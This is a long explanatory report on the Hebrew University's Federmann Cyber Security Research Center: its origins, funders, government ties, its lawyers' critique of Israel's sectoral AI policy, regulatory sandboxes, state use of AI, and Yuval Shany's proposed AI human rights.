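# Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Research Center and Its Work on AI Governance

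## What the Federmann Center is and how its lawyers came to work on AI

The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center is a research centre of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It brings together computer scientists who work on network security and legal scholars who work on the rules for cyberspace and, increasingly, for artificial intelligence. The lawyers make up its Cyber Law Program, in the Faculty of Law. They take positions in current disputes over how Israel should regulate AI, whether AI calls for new human rights, and how international law governs cyber operations and military AI. Much of this work appears under another institution's name because the same people also hold posts at policy institutes, foreign universities and government offices. Understanding the centre's views on AI therefore requires first knowing who these people are and who else employs them.

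David Hay, a computer scientist whose doctorate was on the design of network switches, directs the centre. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former dean of the law faculty, directs the Cyber Law Program. The centre's *People* page listed both in these posts in April 2026. Shany sat on the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, from 2013 to 2020 and chaired it in 2018 and 2019.

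Hay's half belongs to the university's Benin School of Computer Science and Engineering. Its researchers can run experiments on a large test network of switches and routers. Their subjects, according to Cybil Portal's *Federmann Cyber Security Center* entry, include cryptography, secure network protocols and the recovery of large distributed systems. The entry also lists machine learning, but as a way to spot threats and suspicious behaviour, which has little to do with the AI governance questions the lawyers later took up.

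### Origins, money and names

Computer scientists worked at the center before lawyers did. In October 2015, Fraunhofer SIT, a German institute for applied cybersecurity research, described a "newly founded" National Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University in its press release *German and Israeli Research Leaders Join Forces to Launch Global Cybersecurity Center*. Danny Dolev, a computer scientist, headed the center, and the research topics in the release are all technical.

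The law team followed in January 2017. Shoshanna Solomon reported in *The Times of Israel* (in a story dated 4 January on the centre's newsroom page) that Shany would lead 12 researchers on a two-year project, which he hoped to extend by three years. Solomon named the university, Fraunhofer SIT and the Israeli Prime Minister's Office as funders of the centre. The centre had received a grant of NIS 5 million (about $1.3 million) "for the task", but Solomon did not specify which funder had paid it or whether it was for the law project or the centre's work as a whole.

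The team split into three groups. The first asked whether the existing rules on armed conflict between states apply to cyber-warfare and, if not, which rules should. The second studied privacy and intellectual property, asking who is responsible for information stored in the cloud and who owns an idea created online. The third profiled cyber-criminals and looked for ways to deter them. The 12 included Dan Efrony, a retired general who had been the Israeli army's chief lawyer, and Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who drafted the Tallinn Manual, an expert restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations. Shany told Solomon that he did not expect a global cyber convention in the coming years and that the rules would have to develop one sub-sector at a time.

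The list of funders has since changed. The centre's undated *Funders and Partners* page lists the Prime Minister's Office's national cyber initiative, the European Research Council, the Israel Democracy Institute (a Jerusalem think tank), the law faculty's Sacher Institute and the Benin School. It does not include Fraunhofer or any funding amounts.

The Federmann Center is easy to confuse with Fraunhofer's centre at the university, which has produced none of the legal work on AI. The university and Fraunhofer signed a memorandum on that centre in October 2015 and founded it on 21 May 2019 as the Fraunhofer Project Center for Cybersecurity. At the opening, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft presented it as a research and development platform for companies. It has since become the *Fraunhofer Innovation Platform for Cybersecurity at HUJI*, in the same school of computer science. The two centres also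 overlap in people. A speaker biography from Upperside Conferences, *Prof. David Hay*, lists Hay as chair of the Federmann Center, co-director of the Fraunhofer centre and chief scientist of a company, BBT.live.

The public record does not clearly show when or why the centre took the Federmann name. A notice titled *Conference* (2017) uses "International Cyber Security Research Center", and the Israel National Cyber Directorate's poster for a November 2018 event, *The Challenges of Cyber Security Legislation* (2018), uses "Cyber Security Research Center". In the centre's photo *Galleries*, an undated entry for the dedication of the Federmann Center sits between pictures with file names dated 23 September and 4 December 2019, so late 2019 is a fair guess for the naming. The centre's page headed "The Federmann Family" mentions no gift. The AUSTFHU yearbook for 2024/2025 lists Michael Federmann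 as an honorary chair of the university's board of governors, but this does not establish that he paid for the naming. The university's Federmann School of Public Policy and Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality are separate bodies.

### From cyber conflict to AI

The program's descriptions of itself do not mention AI. In August 2026, *About The Center* covered the law of war in cyberspace, privacy and free expression, cybercrime, and intellectual property. A Hebrew statement on another version of the page gives the current focus as international law, the study of regulation, criminology, human rights and private law.

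Most of the entries under *Current Research*, an undated page, are on cyber subjects such as ransomware, online radicalisation and insurance against cyber risks, but a few are on early AI topics. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler was working on an AI policy document, and she, Shany and the computational linguist Omri Abend were developing a model for moderating hate speech that combined people and machines. Under *Individual Research*, Gadi Perl was studying how to regulate self-driving vehicles and Omri Rachum-Twaig was studying the law on robot behaviour. The centre also held an event on smart machines and human law around the time of the dedication, so its interest in AI predates the generative AI boom by some years.

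The center's lawyers seem to have come to AI through several older projects more than through a decision to take it up. Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky had worked on the military use of technology to enhance soldiers before they published an article on human control of autonomous weapons in 2025. Elad Gil, who had worked on foreign relations law and cyber warfare, co-signed the comments on Israel's draft AI policy that the Federmann Center submitted jointly with the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute. A project by Shany and Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky on "re-conceptualizing digital rights" anticipated the subject of what is now the largest body of AI work around the program.

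That body of work belongs to *Three Generations of Digital Human Rights* (the Digital Human Rights project), a five-year research project with money from the European Research Council. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Three Generations of Digital Human Rights* page introduces Shany, its head, as "of the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center", and the project has researchers on three continents. The three generations, as CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, sets them out, are these:

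- existing rights that courts and treaty bodies adapt to life online, such as online privacy
- new digital rights, such as a right to access the internet
- new holders of rights and duties, such as virtual persons, or online platforms that exercise something close to a state's power

The project also covers protections other than legal rights, such as platforms' community standards and "rights by design". None of this is specific to AI, but the third generation could clearly extend to it, since a system that makes decisions about people raises the question of who has duties to them and what those duties are.

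The project's publications reflect the turn to AI. Its *Publications* page lists 13 journal articles and papers from 2023 to 2026. Five are about AI or autonomous weapons, two from 2024 and three from 2025. The rest deal with internet shutdowns, content moderation, digital evidence and the reach of human rights treaties. The blog posts also lean toward AI, with pieces on the Council of Europe's AI convention and a European ruling about automated credit scores. In May 2025 Shany and Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew sent the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights an expert submission on its draft study of AI and robotics, under the names of the law faculty and the project.

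The project brought European funding, several early-career researchers and a reason to treat AI as a human rights question. It also made it harder to attribute work to the centre, because only some of the project's posts ran on the Cyber Law Program's blog. Shany, who has proposed an AI bill of rights, published a 2024 piece on a right to human-to-human interaction on the blog of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where he is a fellow. The centre put its name to the joint comments on AI policy, but most of the rest is safely described only as work by scholars of the centre.

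The program's website also has a section for the Clinic on Human Rights in Cyberspace, where law students supervised by faculty represent victims of online harassment, impersonation and image-based abuse. *Defending Rights in the Digital Age* (Steigman, 2026) describes one case in which a court ordered Meta to disclose information about the accounts that had harassed a young Bedouin woman for two years. The clinic formally belongs to the law faculty's Clinical Legal Education Center, and its academic instructor is Yaël Ronen, an affiliate of the Federmann Center.

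Several professors affiliated with the centre do their own AI research outside the program. The best known in AI governance is Noam Kolt, an assistant professor in both law and computer science, who advised Google DeepMind on research during his doctorate and was on the team that tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour. His article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of agency, which deal with what happens when one person acts for another, to AI systems that carry out tasks for users. As with human agents, the AI agent knows more than the person it acts for, has discretion, and may not be loyal, but Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts at such speed and scale. Among the other affiliates, Michal Shur-Ofry studies policy responses to AI's systemic effects, and Einat Albin leads a project on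 the legal duties of technology firms as well as employers when AI enters the workplace.

### Ties to government and policy institutes

Shany is a senior research fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute and was earlier its vice-president, according to a talk announcement by CFHU, the university's Canadian friends' association. The institute is also one of the program's listed partners. Tal Mimran, the centre's former research director, writes on AI on the battlefield. He is now an associate professor at Zefat Academic College and a senior research fellow at the Tachlith Institute, and he remains a research affiliate of the Digital Human Rights project. Before his academic career he was a legal adviser in the army and worked at the Ministry of Justice.

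Other affiliates have held, or still hold, posts inside the state. The biographies on the centre's own site disclose all of the following.

| Affiliate | Post | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cedric Sabbah | AI governance lead, National Digital Agency | since April 2025 |
| Amit Sheniak | Cyber policy coordinator and analyst, Ministry of Defense | listed in April 2026 |
| Naama Daniel | Deputy legal adviser, Economic Affairs Committee of the Israeli parliament | since 2022 |
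| Vered Zlaikha | Head of international cyber policy, National Cyber Directorate | former |
| Dan Efrony | Military Advocate General | 2011–2015 |
| Ron Shamir | Head of the technology division, Israeli Security Agency | until 2015 |

Sabbah is the best example of how such ties can help research. In his previous job, at the office of the deputy attorney general for international law, he led negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. He now develops AI policy and puts it into practice across ministries, so few people are better placed to read an academic's proposal on AI in government. Researchers can also learn from practitioners. Efrony oversaw legal advice to the army's cyber units, and probably few scholars of cyber operations have seen how commanders use that advice.

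An event in November 2018 illustrates the worry about independence. The National Cyber Directorate, the state's cyber defence agency, organised a conference and workshop with the Cyber Law Program and two policy institutes. The subject was a draft law that would define the directorate's own powers and make it the national standard setter for cybersecurity. Shany gave greetings at the workshop and the head of the directorate spoke after him, according to the programme of the Israel Democracy Institute's *Challenges of Cyber Security Legislation on the New Draft Cybersecurity Law*. A supporter of the arrangement would say that critics got a hearing before parliament voted, while a sceptic would say that the agency chose its critics and that the program had funding from the Prime Minister's Office, which the directorate was part of.

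The Center's affiliates criticise the state in public. Shany's post on a cybersecurity bill is titled "Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things", and Amir Cahane, a research fellow on the Digital Human Rights project, titled his 2026 post on police spyware "Too Much, Too Late". Such posts are evidence against any crude claim that the state controls the Center's work. They are weaker evidence against the subtler risk that people who expect to work with an agency again choose milder questions. That risk seems most serious for military AI, where outsiders can check little and several of the scholars once advised the army. European funding reduces the Center's dependence on Israeli public money but doesn't affect personal ties.

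### The centres at Tel Aviv, Haifa and Bar-Ilan

State backing is the norm among Israel's university cyber centres. Tel Aviv University opened its centre in 2014 as a joint initiative with the national cyber authorities, and by 2023 it had more than 50 faculty members and 200 researchers, in fields from engineering to the humanities (Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, 2023). It also started with more money than Hebrew University's centre. The Jerusalem Post's *TAU establishes new center for Cyber Interdisciplinary research* put its initial research fund at NIS 10 million a year, twice the total grant that Solomon reported for the Jerusalem centre, and Tel Aviv University linked the launch to a donor's $20 million initiative.

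The University of Haifa is the closer rival in law. The National Cyber Bureau chose it to lead a research centre on cyber, law and policy, according to the university's *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*. The Center for Cyber, Law and Policy's *Call for Proposals 2026* (2026) still offered grants in collaboration with the National Cyber Directorate. The two law programs held a joint conference on human rights in December 2017. Sheniak is a fellow at both, and Shereshevsky, a former postdoctoral fellow in Jerusalem, now teaches law at Haifa.

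The Federmann Center's lawyers still work on AI in a center named for cyber security, while Bar-Ilan University separates law from the technical disciplines. The Bar-Ilan Center for Research in Applied Cryptography and Cyber Security, which the directorate also supports, draws its members from computer science, mathematics and computer engineering. Bar-Ilan's lawyers have their own BIU Law, Data & AI Lab, whose research areas range from algorithmic adjudication to health.

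## How Israel should regulate AI, including the state's own use of it

Israel has no general law on AI. In 2022 and 2023 the government decided to leave AI rules to the existing regulators of fields such as finance, health and transport. The Federmann Center and the Tachlith Institute accepted that there would be no general law but asked for a national regulator with binding authority over the others. The main disagreement is over whether officials who can only advise the regulators can prevent gaps and conflicts between them.

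### The government's case

On 30 October 2022, the innovation and justice ministries asked for public comments on a draft AI policy. The minister of innovation endorsed the final version in December 2023. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023), an English summary of the policy, recommends that each sectoral regulator decide whether its field needs AI rules. Any rules should follow the approach of leading countries and international organisations, and be stricter for riskier uses. Regulators should prefer soft law, meaning non-binding standards, and should test measures before making them permanent.

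One reason for this approach is that Israel's contract, tort, consumer and privacy law already covers much of what can go wrong with an AI system, and detailed rules govern medical diagnosis, vehicle safety, banking and insurance. A banking supervisor already knows how a wrong credit decision affects a borrower, while a new AI authority would have to learn it. The ministry also pointed out that general duties can be counterproductive. Much of the value of an AI system lies in automation, so requiring a person to take part in every decision could remove the reason for using it, and a broad duty to explain decisions could be expensive and technically hard to meet.

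Israel also has an economic reason to hold off on a general AI law. High-tech brings in 18% of its GDP and half of its exports, according to an analysis of the policy by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If a small exporting country passes its own AI statute early, its companies may have to comply with one set of rules at home and another abroad. The ministry did not rule out a general law, and recommended that the government periodically reassess the need for one. Its position is therefore mostly a judgment about timing, which makes it easier to defend than a refusal to legislate.

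### A regulator of regulators

Elad Gil and Tal Mimran signed the reply with their Tachlith Institute titles but presented it as the position of both institutions. Tachlith has published it without a date. They refer to *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the US Supreme Court was about to hear, so they probably wrote it in the winter of 2022–23.

Gil and Mimran called the government's preference for innovation "rational and understandable", but objected that the draft gave regulators an "eclectic menu" of tools and left each regulator to choose among them. They expected some uses of AI to fall under two or three regulators with conflicting rules and others to fall under none. General-purpose systems worried them most, because a chatbot that answers medical, financial and legal questions falls under no single regulator, and each regulator sees only its own part of the problem. Tort or discrimination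 law could also be read one way in health and another in banking.

The draft's answer was a government "focal point" for information and coordination. Gil and Mimran doubted that a body without legal powers could bring regulators into line, and proposed a national regulator that could:

- set binding policy for AI applications that cut across industries
- issue guidelines to the sectoral regulators, including on how to read existing law
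- re-examine a sectoral regulator's decision on regulatory policy when someone harmed by it complains, with binding effect
- advise the government on how to develop the policy further

They meant this as a compromise between a general AI law, which they thought would significantly harm Israeli industry, and purely sectoral rules, which they thought would become inconsistent. Sectoral regulators would keep writing the rules for their own fields, within limits set by the national regulator. They also expected a commercial benefit, because one body could follow European law closely and prepare Israeli firms for it.

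The power to re-examine decisions goes well beyond coordination. A company that disliked a ruling by the banking supervisor could take the policy question to the AI regulator and perhaps win. Gil and Mimran did not explain how this would apply to a regulator whose independence is protected by statute, such as the central bank.

Gil and Mimran's model was the 2018 draft law on the National Cyber Directorate, which the Cyber Law Program had helped to debate at a conference that November. Under the draft, the directorate would guide the sectoral regulators on cyber defence. It was still not law when they cited it. A successor bill passed its first reading in parliament only on 8 June 2026, with no votes against, as Anna Barsky reported in The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. It has a similar structure, in which units inside the ministries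 would supervise essential organisations, each in its own area, under the directorate's professional guidance. The bill needed two more readings, and by mid-November a new parliament was sitting, according to IsraelInfo's report on the 26th Knesset's first bills (2026).

This history supports both sides. Legislators have shown they can accept one body guiding many regulators, at least where national security is at stake. But they took more than seven years to get from the draft to a first reading, whereas an advisory centre can start work without a statute.

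### The Crootof-Ard method and the diagnosis machine

The reply's other proposal was that all regulators and government lawyers share a common approach, which Gil and Mimran took from a 2021 article by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Under this approach, a new technology does not always need new law, so officials should first find out exactly what has become uncertain.

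Gil and Mimran give the example of a clinic that installs a machine to analyse patients' scans and data. At the first stage, officials sort their doubts into three groups. Application uncertainty is about whether the existing rules on medical equipment cover an AI-based machine. Normative uncertainty arises if the rules cover the machine but might not achieve their purpose. Institutional uncertainty is about whether the Ministry of Health or the Privacy Protection Authority has the expertise and legal power to settle the first two questions.

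At the second stage, officials choose a provisional response while they still lack information. By default, they allow the technology, so clinics may use the machine under existing rules until its drawbacks become clearer. Where the known risk is significant, officials may restrict the technology or ban it. The reply does not extend its example this far, but a machine that only sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans might be allowed, while one that sends patients home before any doctor has looked at their scans might be restricted or banned.

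In the third stage, officials choose a lasting solution. They can extend the existing law to the machine, write new rules (such as requiring a new approval after each major software update) or build a new regulatory regime.

The method stops people from proposing a new law when the real problem is that a ministry lacks engineers. But it cannot make two regulators agree. Even if both apply it correctly, the health ministry could find that its equipment rules work well while the privacy authority finds that they miss the main danger. Gil and Mimran wanted the Ministry of Justice's legislative department to guide the method's use across government, but someone with authority would still have to settle such a disagreement.

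### When to make binding rules early

Gil and Mimran supported soft law as the general approach and named two conditions that could justify departing from it. One is that a use of AI has an immediate and significant effect on human rights, and the other is a concern that rules made later would struggle to protect those rights. They did not state clearly whether a case must meet both. This matters for uses such as automated credit scoring, which plainly affects rights but which a legislature could probably still regulate in five years.

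Their test case, social media companies' use of AI to filter what people post, meets both. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gave platforms broad immunity for users' posts and left them free to remove content. With that protection, the companies built automated tools that came to determine how freely billions of people could speak online, and how safe and private they were there. Legislators reacted much later. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts for their political viewpoint, and the EU required platforms to publish their removal policies and data on what they take down. Israeli courts began to hold search engines responsible for autocomplete suggestions and for false results that they refused to remove. Gil and Mimran thought these measures had probably come too late, because the platforms had become powerful and their incentives had already led to harmful content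 and removal without due process.

The example shows convincingly that a permissive early approach can become hard to change. The US Supreme Court later decided *Gonzalez*, in May 2023, without ruling on the immunity. But the example is weaker evidence of what a regulator should have done. Gil and Mimran quote a well-known observation that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early, and that by the time they appear the technology is extremely difficult to control. The difficulty of prediction is a reason to distrust early rules. The Texas and EU laws also have conflicting aims, which suggests that legislators in 2005 would not have agreed on what to prevent. The reply proposes only "a regulatory tool" to promote accountability, without choosing between liability, reporting duties and a right of appeal.

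### What the government adopted

The final policy kept the sectoral approach and turned the focal point into an AI Policy Coordination Center. The table compares the main requests in the joint comments with what the government did.

| Request in the joint comments | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A national regulator with binding powers | A centre that advises regulators, promotes coordination and updates the policy |
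| Binding re-examination of sectoral decisions | Not among the centre's functions |
| One method for all regulators | Shared ethical principles and a planned risk management tool, neither binding |
| Earlier binding rules for AI that affects rights | No AI-specific statute by mid-2026 |

The ministry's reasoning comes close to the Crootof-Ard method in one place. The ministry wrote that lawmakers may need to act when existing rules do not fully capture a technology's effects, or when applying them gives a socially undesirable result. These conditions roughly match the method's application and normative questions, but the resemblance does not prove that the joint comments influenced the ministry.

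Outside readers quickly raised the same doubt as Gil and Mimran. IAPP noted that the new centre would have no enforcement powers and little authority to make decisions, and that most existing regulators, with the possible exception of the privacy authority, might lack the skills to write AI guidance. It expected foreign customers' contracts to do more than the policy to make Israeli firms behave responsibly. If so, alignment with Europe may not need a national regulator either. According to Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*, the government had barely begun to staff the centre and had not yet allocated the centre's funding.

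The State Comptroller, who audits the government, examined AI policy between June 2023 and March 2024. He reported in *National Preparedness in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government had never approved the policy's principles and that Israel lagged behind the EU on regulation. He also found that no government body had overall responsibility for AI, but this criticism was mainly about the national AI programme and its budgets. He praised the ministry for setting up the coordination centre, and recommended that the ministries consider either a law like the EU's or sectoral rules.

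### Coordination without power since 2023

Finance is the government's best evidence that officials from several bodies can agree on a common approach to AI without a national regulator forcing them to. An inter-ministerial team published its final report on AI in the financial sector in December 2025. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the report's approach as risk-based, with particular attention to high-risk uses, explanations, disclosure to customers and human involvement. Banks and insurers would stay responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others. But the report only makes recommendations. Israel's financial regulators are also unusually expert and powerful, so the example is poor evidence for fields with weaker regulators.

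The best evidence for Gil and Mimran's argument is probably how Israel treats training data. In December 2022 the Ministry of Justice published an opinion that developers may generally train AI models on copyrighted works without permission. In April 2025 the Privacy Protection Authority, part of the same ministry, published a draft guideline that was fairly strict about collecting personal data from websites and required the consent of the people concerned. The Legal 500, a guide to law firms, describes both documents in its 2026 chapter on Israel, along with the current approach of assessing AI's effect on each area of law separately. The documents do not contradict each other, since copyright and privacy protect different people. But a developer who wants to train a model on a scraped website needs a single answer covering both, and no official has the authority to give one.

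The government did create a central AI body in September 2025, though for another purpose, when Resolution 3375 set up a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service* (2025), by Rita Golstein-Galperin of the Israel Democracy Institute, compares the resolution with the advice of the committee behind it. The committee, led by Jacob Nagel, had wanted the directorate's powers set out in law, but the government only told the directorate's head to examine whether legislation was needed. Golstein-Galperin notes that the National Economic Council began in a similar way in 2006 and still has no statute.

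The directorate has so far worked on building capacity. The cabinet approved the directorate's preliminary work plan in May 2026 (J-Wire, *Israel launches new AI strategy*, 2026) and a national plan in June (Benson, *Israel Approves National AI Plan to Strengthen Technological Self-Reliance*, 2026). *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, Assaf Gilead's August article in The Jerusalem Post, lists the plan's contents: school lessons, the return of 100 scientists from abroad, a quantum computer and up to 100,000 Nvidia processors, with no itemised budget. A new national institute followed in November, with a target of five missions within a year in areas such as health and education (i24NEWS, *Israel's AI chief*, 2026). In answer to a question about whether Israel has an AI regulator and what it can enforce, The Legal 500's chapter describes the directorate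 and its goals but names no enforcement powers.

Legislation has advanced only on narrow subjects. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee began discussing mandatory labels for deepfakes in election propaganda, according to Gabay's article on the proposed election law (2026). The Legal 500 predicted no general AI law within a year.

On this record, Gil and Mimran were right that an advisory centre would not produce uniform policy, but public sources do not yet show the damage they predicted. Those sources document gaps and slow progress, but no case in which two Israeli regulators gave a company conflicting orders about AI.

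### Sandboxes for driverless cars and fintech

The government's preferred tool for learning before it legislates is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm is temporarily exempt from certain rules. In *Nascent regulatory sandbox frameworks for AI in Israel*, Cahane and Sierra (2025) studied how Israel has designed its sandboxes. Amir Cahane is a fellow of the Cyber Law Program, Michael Sierra is a doctoral student whom Shany co-supervises, and the Digital Human Rights project helped pay for the study. The study draws on laws, bills and policy papers, so its findings concern design more than results.

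The only sandbox in operation is for driverless cars. Two traffic regulations had impeded trials. One required a driver to keep control of the steering wheel, and the other allowed registration only for vehicles that met international standards, which did not exist for driverless cars. A 2022 amendment let the transport authorities waive such rules for trials, including paid passenger services. An operator must be a company registered in Israel, staff a control centre that can intervene at any time, and report safety incidents. Permits last three years and can be extended to nine in total, and the National Traffic Commissioner can suspend or revoke them. The northern city of Nahariya was the first to have an autonomous bus on a regular public route under these rules.

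The fintech sandbox is still a bill, published in January 2021. It would put a committee of five financial authorities in charge, with one track for firms that need a licence and another for firms that need only guidance. Cahane and Sierra doubt that the committee would work smoothly, because Israeli agencies have a history of rivalry. The financial team's 2024 interim report also called the structure potentially cumbersome. It proposed letting each regulator run its own sandbox in its core field, which is nearly the opposite of what Gil and Mimran would recommend for the same problem.

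In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice added general guidelines for any regulator that wants a sandbox. The guidelines divide a trial into four phases: assessing whether it suits a sandbox, planning it, running it, and deciding whether to extend it, end it, approve the product or change the law. Cahane and Sierra found that the guidelines cover procedure carefully but give little detail on data governance, explanations and bias, the problems most specific to AI.

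Cahane and Sierra's most important doubt is that a sandbox offers relief from rules, and Israel has no AI-specific rules to relax. The driverless car trials suspend traffic law, but do little about algorithmic accountability in general. They therefore suggest "reverse sandboxes", in which a regulator temporarily adds constraints to an unregulated technology to learn which ones to keep. The 2023 policy already mentions the idea. Cahane and Sierra also warn that sandboxes may postpone difficult decisions, and that it is too early to judge whether Israel's have encouraged innovation safely.

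### The state as a user of AI

Cahane and Sierra note that sandboxes may be a poor fit for the public sector, where the regulator may also be the user or even the developer. Sectoral regulation as a whole has the same problem. The 2023 policy covers the private sector and leaves government use to separate work. The joint comments also focus on private operators.

Ministries already use AI. Golstein-Galperin describes an employment service that has used it to match job seekers with vacancies since 2024, and a Justice Ministry tool that helps check the quality of public defenders' work. The registrar of non-profits uses AI to issue the annual certificates of proper management that about 23,000 organisations need for tax benefits and public tenders. Average response times fell from 45 days to one hour, and inspectors now focus on the files the system flags. In September 2025 the state's accountant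 general said that AI would replace 20,000 civil servants, about a third of ministry staff, in the coming years.

The National Digital Agency, where Sabbah leads on AI governance, and the two ministries published a draft guide to responsible AI use in the public sector in June 2025. The Legal 500 dates the guide itself to May 2026 and reports that it requires active human intervention to limit errors and bias. Two months before that date, in a March 2026 case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, the Supreme Court held that a public body acts improperly if it relies blindly on AI output, and that it may not hand over human discretion where individual rights are at stake. The ruling is close to the right to a human decision that human rights lawyers have proposed, and unlike guidance, it binds authorities.

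It is unclear how much human checking is enough. If the registrar's inspectors look mainly at flagged files, most certificates are presumably issued with little human attention. That may be harmless when an application is approved, but it would be harder to defend if the system missed corruption or flagged some kinds of organisation more often than others. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does either without figures on its errors.

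Such questions fall within Gadi Perl's research on algorithmic transparency in the public sector, though few of its results seem to be public so far. Golstein-Galperin draws on a 2024 work by Shwartz Altshuler and Perl to explain why AI projects often fail between the pilot and full use, when they have to fit existing systems and habits.

Cahane has also studied the use of data in lawmaking, police spyware, and proposed changes to the law governing the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic intelligence service. These are the hardest cases for the government's model. Soft law offers little protection to people who do not know that the state is watching them. Bank supervisors can demand explanations and withdraw licences, but nobody licenses the police or the security service, so limits on them have to come from statute, the attorney general and the courts.

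The public record is thinnest on defence uses of AI. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves these uses to the bodies responsible for them and does not describe the rules those bodies follow. For the civilian ministries, there are lists of projects and a guide, but little independent evidence on how often the systems err or how often officials overrule them.

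## Whether AI calls for new human rights

AI puts pressure on rights that treaties already protect, such as privacy and equality. It has also led to demands for rights that no global treaty mentions, such as having a person rather than a machine decide one's case. Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, proposed seven rights to address both. He wrote the white paper during a fellowship at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and took sole responsibility for its conclusions, so it does not represent the Federmann Center's position. His opponents think existing rights are enough if courts and governments apply them well. Both sides want many of the same protections. Their main disagreements are over whether people need a new right to a human decision and whether judges or political bodies should develop it.

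### How far old rights can stretch

In *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, Shany (2023) set out the reasoning behind the three generations of digital rights (old rights reinterpreted, new rights, and new holders of rights and duties), which he had developed with Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky. Freedom of expression is easy to reinterpret because the 1966 treaty on civil and political rights protects speech through any media. The reasoning behind the right still changes, because the law was meant to release more information when it was scarce, and online there is so much that harmful material can crowd out the useful. A right not to be subject to automated decisions belongs to the second generation because it has no close offline parallel.

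Shany acknowledges that creating new rights is risky, because a lawyer who declares an old right unsuitable before a new one exists may leave people with neither. But keeping an unsuitable right also leaves people poorly protected and reassures states and companies that they can carry on as before.

The alternative is for judges to read new protections into old treaties. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, tested this approach against three sources of a treaty's meaning: its text, its drafters' intentions, and the legitimate expectations of its member states. Limits on mass data collection pass fairly easily, since the drafters wanted to protect private life from whatever might threaten it. A right to a human decision is harder to derive this way. Replacing an official with an algorithm does not in itself intrude further into anyone's private life, so Shany thinks privacy is the wrong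 basis for such a right.

The right to privacy is also already overloaded. Courts and UN bodies have extended it to reputation, air pollution, forced evictions and personal data. Shany calls the result a "mega-human right", too broad to give clear guidance and almost impossible for one institution to monitor. States may object that judges who keep extending a treaty are legislating without a mandate.

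### Too general or too technical

Shany's white paper tests governments' many new AI rules against the usual features of human rights law. Human rights belong to everyone, cannot be taken away, rank above ordinary law, and bind states. Human rights treaties are also moderately detailed. They define what a right covers and when a state may limit it, but leave out engineering details.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is too general by this standard. It requires states to adopt or maintain measures on dignity, transparency, equality and privacy, but gives a ministry little idea of what to do. In the University of Oxford podcast interview *AI and Human Rights* (2025), Shany compared its principles to motherhood and apple pie. The drafters had considered adding a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the talks told Shany that the idea was dropped as politically unfeasible.

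The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and had not entered into force when Shany published the white paper in November 2025. Israel signed on the opening day. Cedric Sabbah, now an affiliate of the centre, played a leading part in the negotiations. Signing shows support, but Israel would have to ratify the convention to be bound by it.

The EU's AI Act has the opposite problem. For instance, it bans systems that use subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's choices and cause significant harm, but it doesn't always make clear which human right a rule protects. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does set out rights, but they apply only to cases connected to the EU and have wide exceptions.

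Shany's preferred model is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. It set out five rights in an average of 234 words each, followed by the reasons for them, their requirements for automated systems and real examples. It was never binding, and the next administration abandoned it, which suggests that such a text may not last long without legal force.

### What technology companies owe

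Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI systems and often run them. The UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights set out a responsibility for companies to respect human rights wherever they operate. John Ruggie, who led the work on the principles, based this responsibility on society's expectations rather than binding law.

Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, examined how well that law works for technology firms. Meta has gone furthest, and its Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts much as a court would review a government's limits on speech. But Meta decides what the board may review, and no other large technology company has a similar body. UN experts have also written to companies about spyware, hate speech and content rules, but most of their letters got no answer. These efforts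 focus on free expression and deal much less with automated decisions or control over personal data.

In the white paper, Shany expects companies to assess risks, test systems before launch, handle complaints and help victims obtain a remedy. He expects states to regulate companies and make sure that someone is liable. Since the text would be non-binding, he largely sets aside whether human rights law can bind a company directly, although he wants the law to develop that way. This makes the proposal easier to accept, but it postpones the question that matters most to someone in a dispute with a bank or a chatbot provider.

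### The seven rights

The table compares existing human rights law with what each proposed right would add.

| Proposed right | What existing law gives | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | Rights to health, education and the benefits of science | Access to safe, reliable systems that are reasonably available, with some choice between them |
| Privacy protection | A general right to privacy | Rules for a system's whole life cycle, including what it infers about people, and less reliance on consent |
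| Freedom from algorithmic bias | A ban on discrimination | Testing for unequal results, and cover for indirect proxies and unfairness across society |
| Transparency and explanation | Reasons for court judgments, bans on arbitrary detention, a right to seek information | Notice that an algorithm is in use, and explanations from companies as well as states |
| Protection from manipulation | Freedom of thought and opinion | Cover for weaker influence, such as deceptive design or posing as a human |
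| Human decision and interaction | Some protection in court proceedings and against degrading treatment | A way to opt out or appeal to a person in important matters, and human contact in sensitive services |
| Accountability | A remedy when a state violates a right | Duties along the whole supply chain, and sometimes strict liability or a reversed burden of proof |

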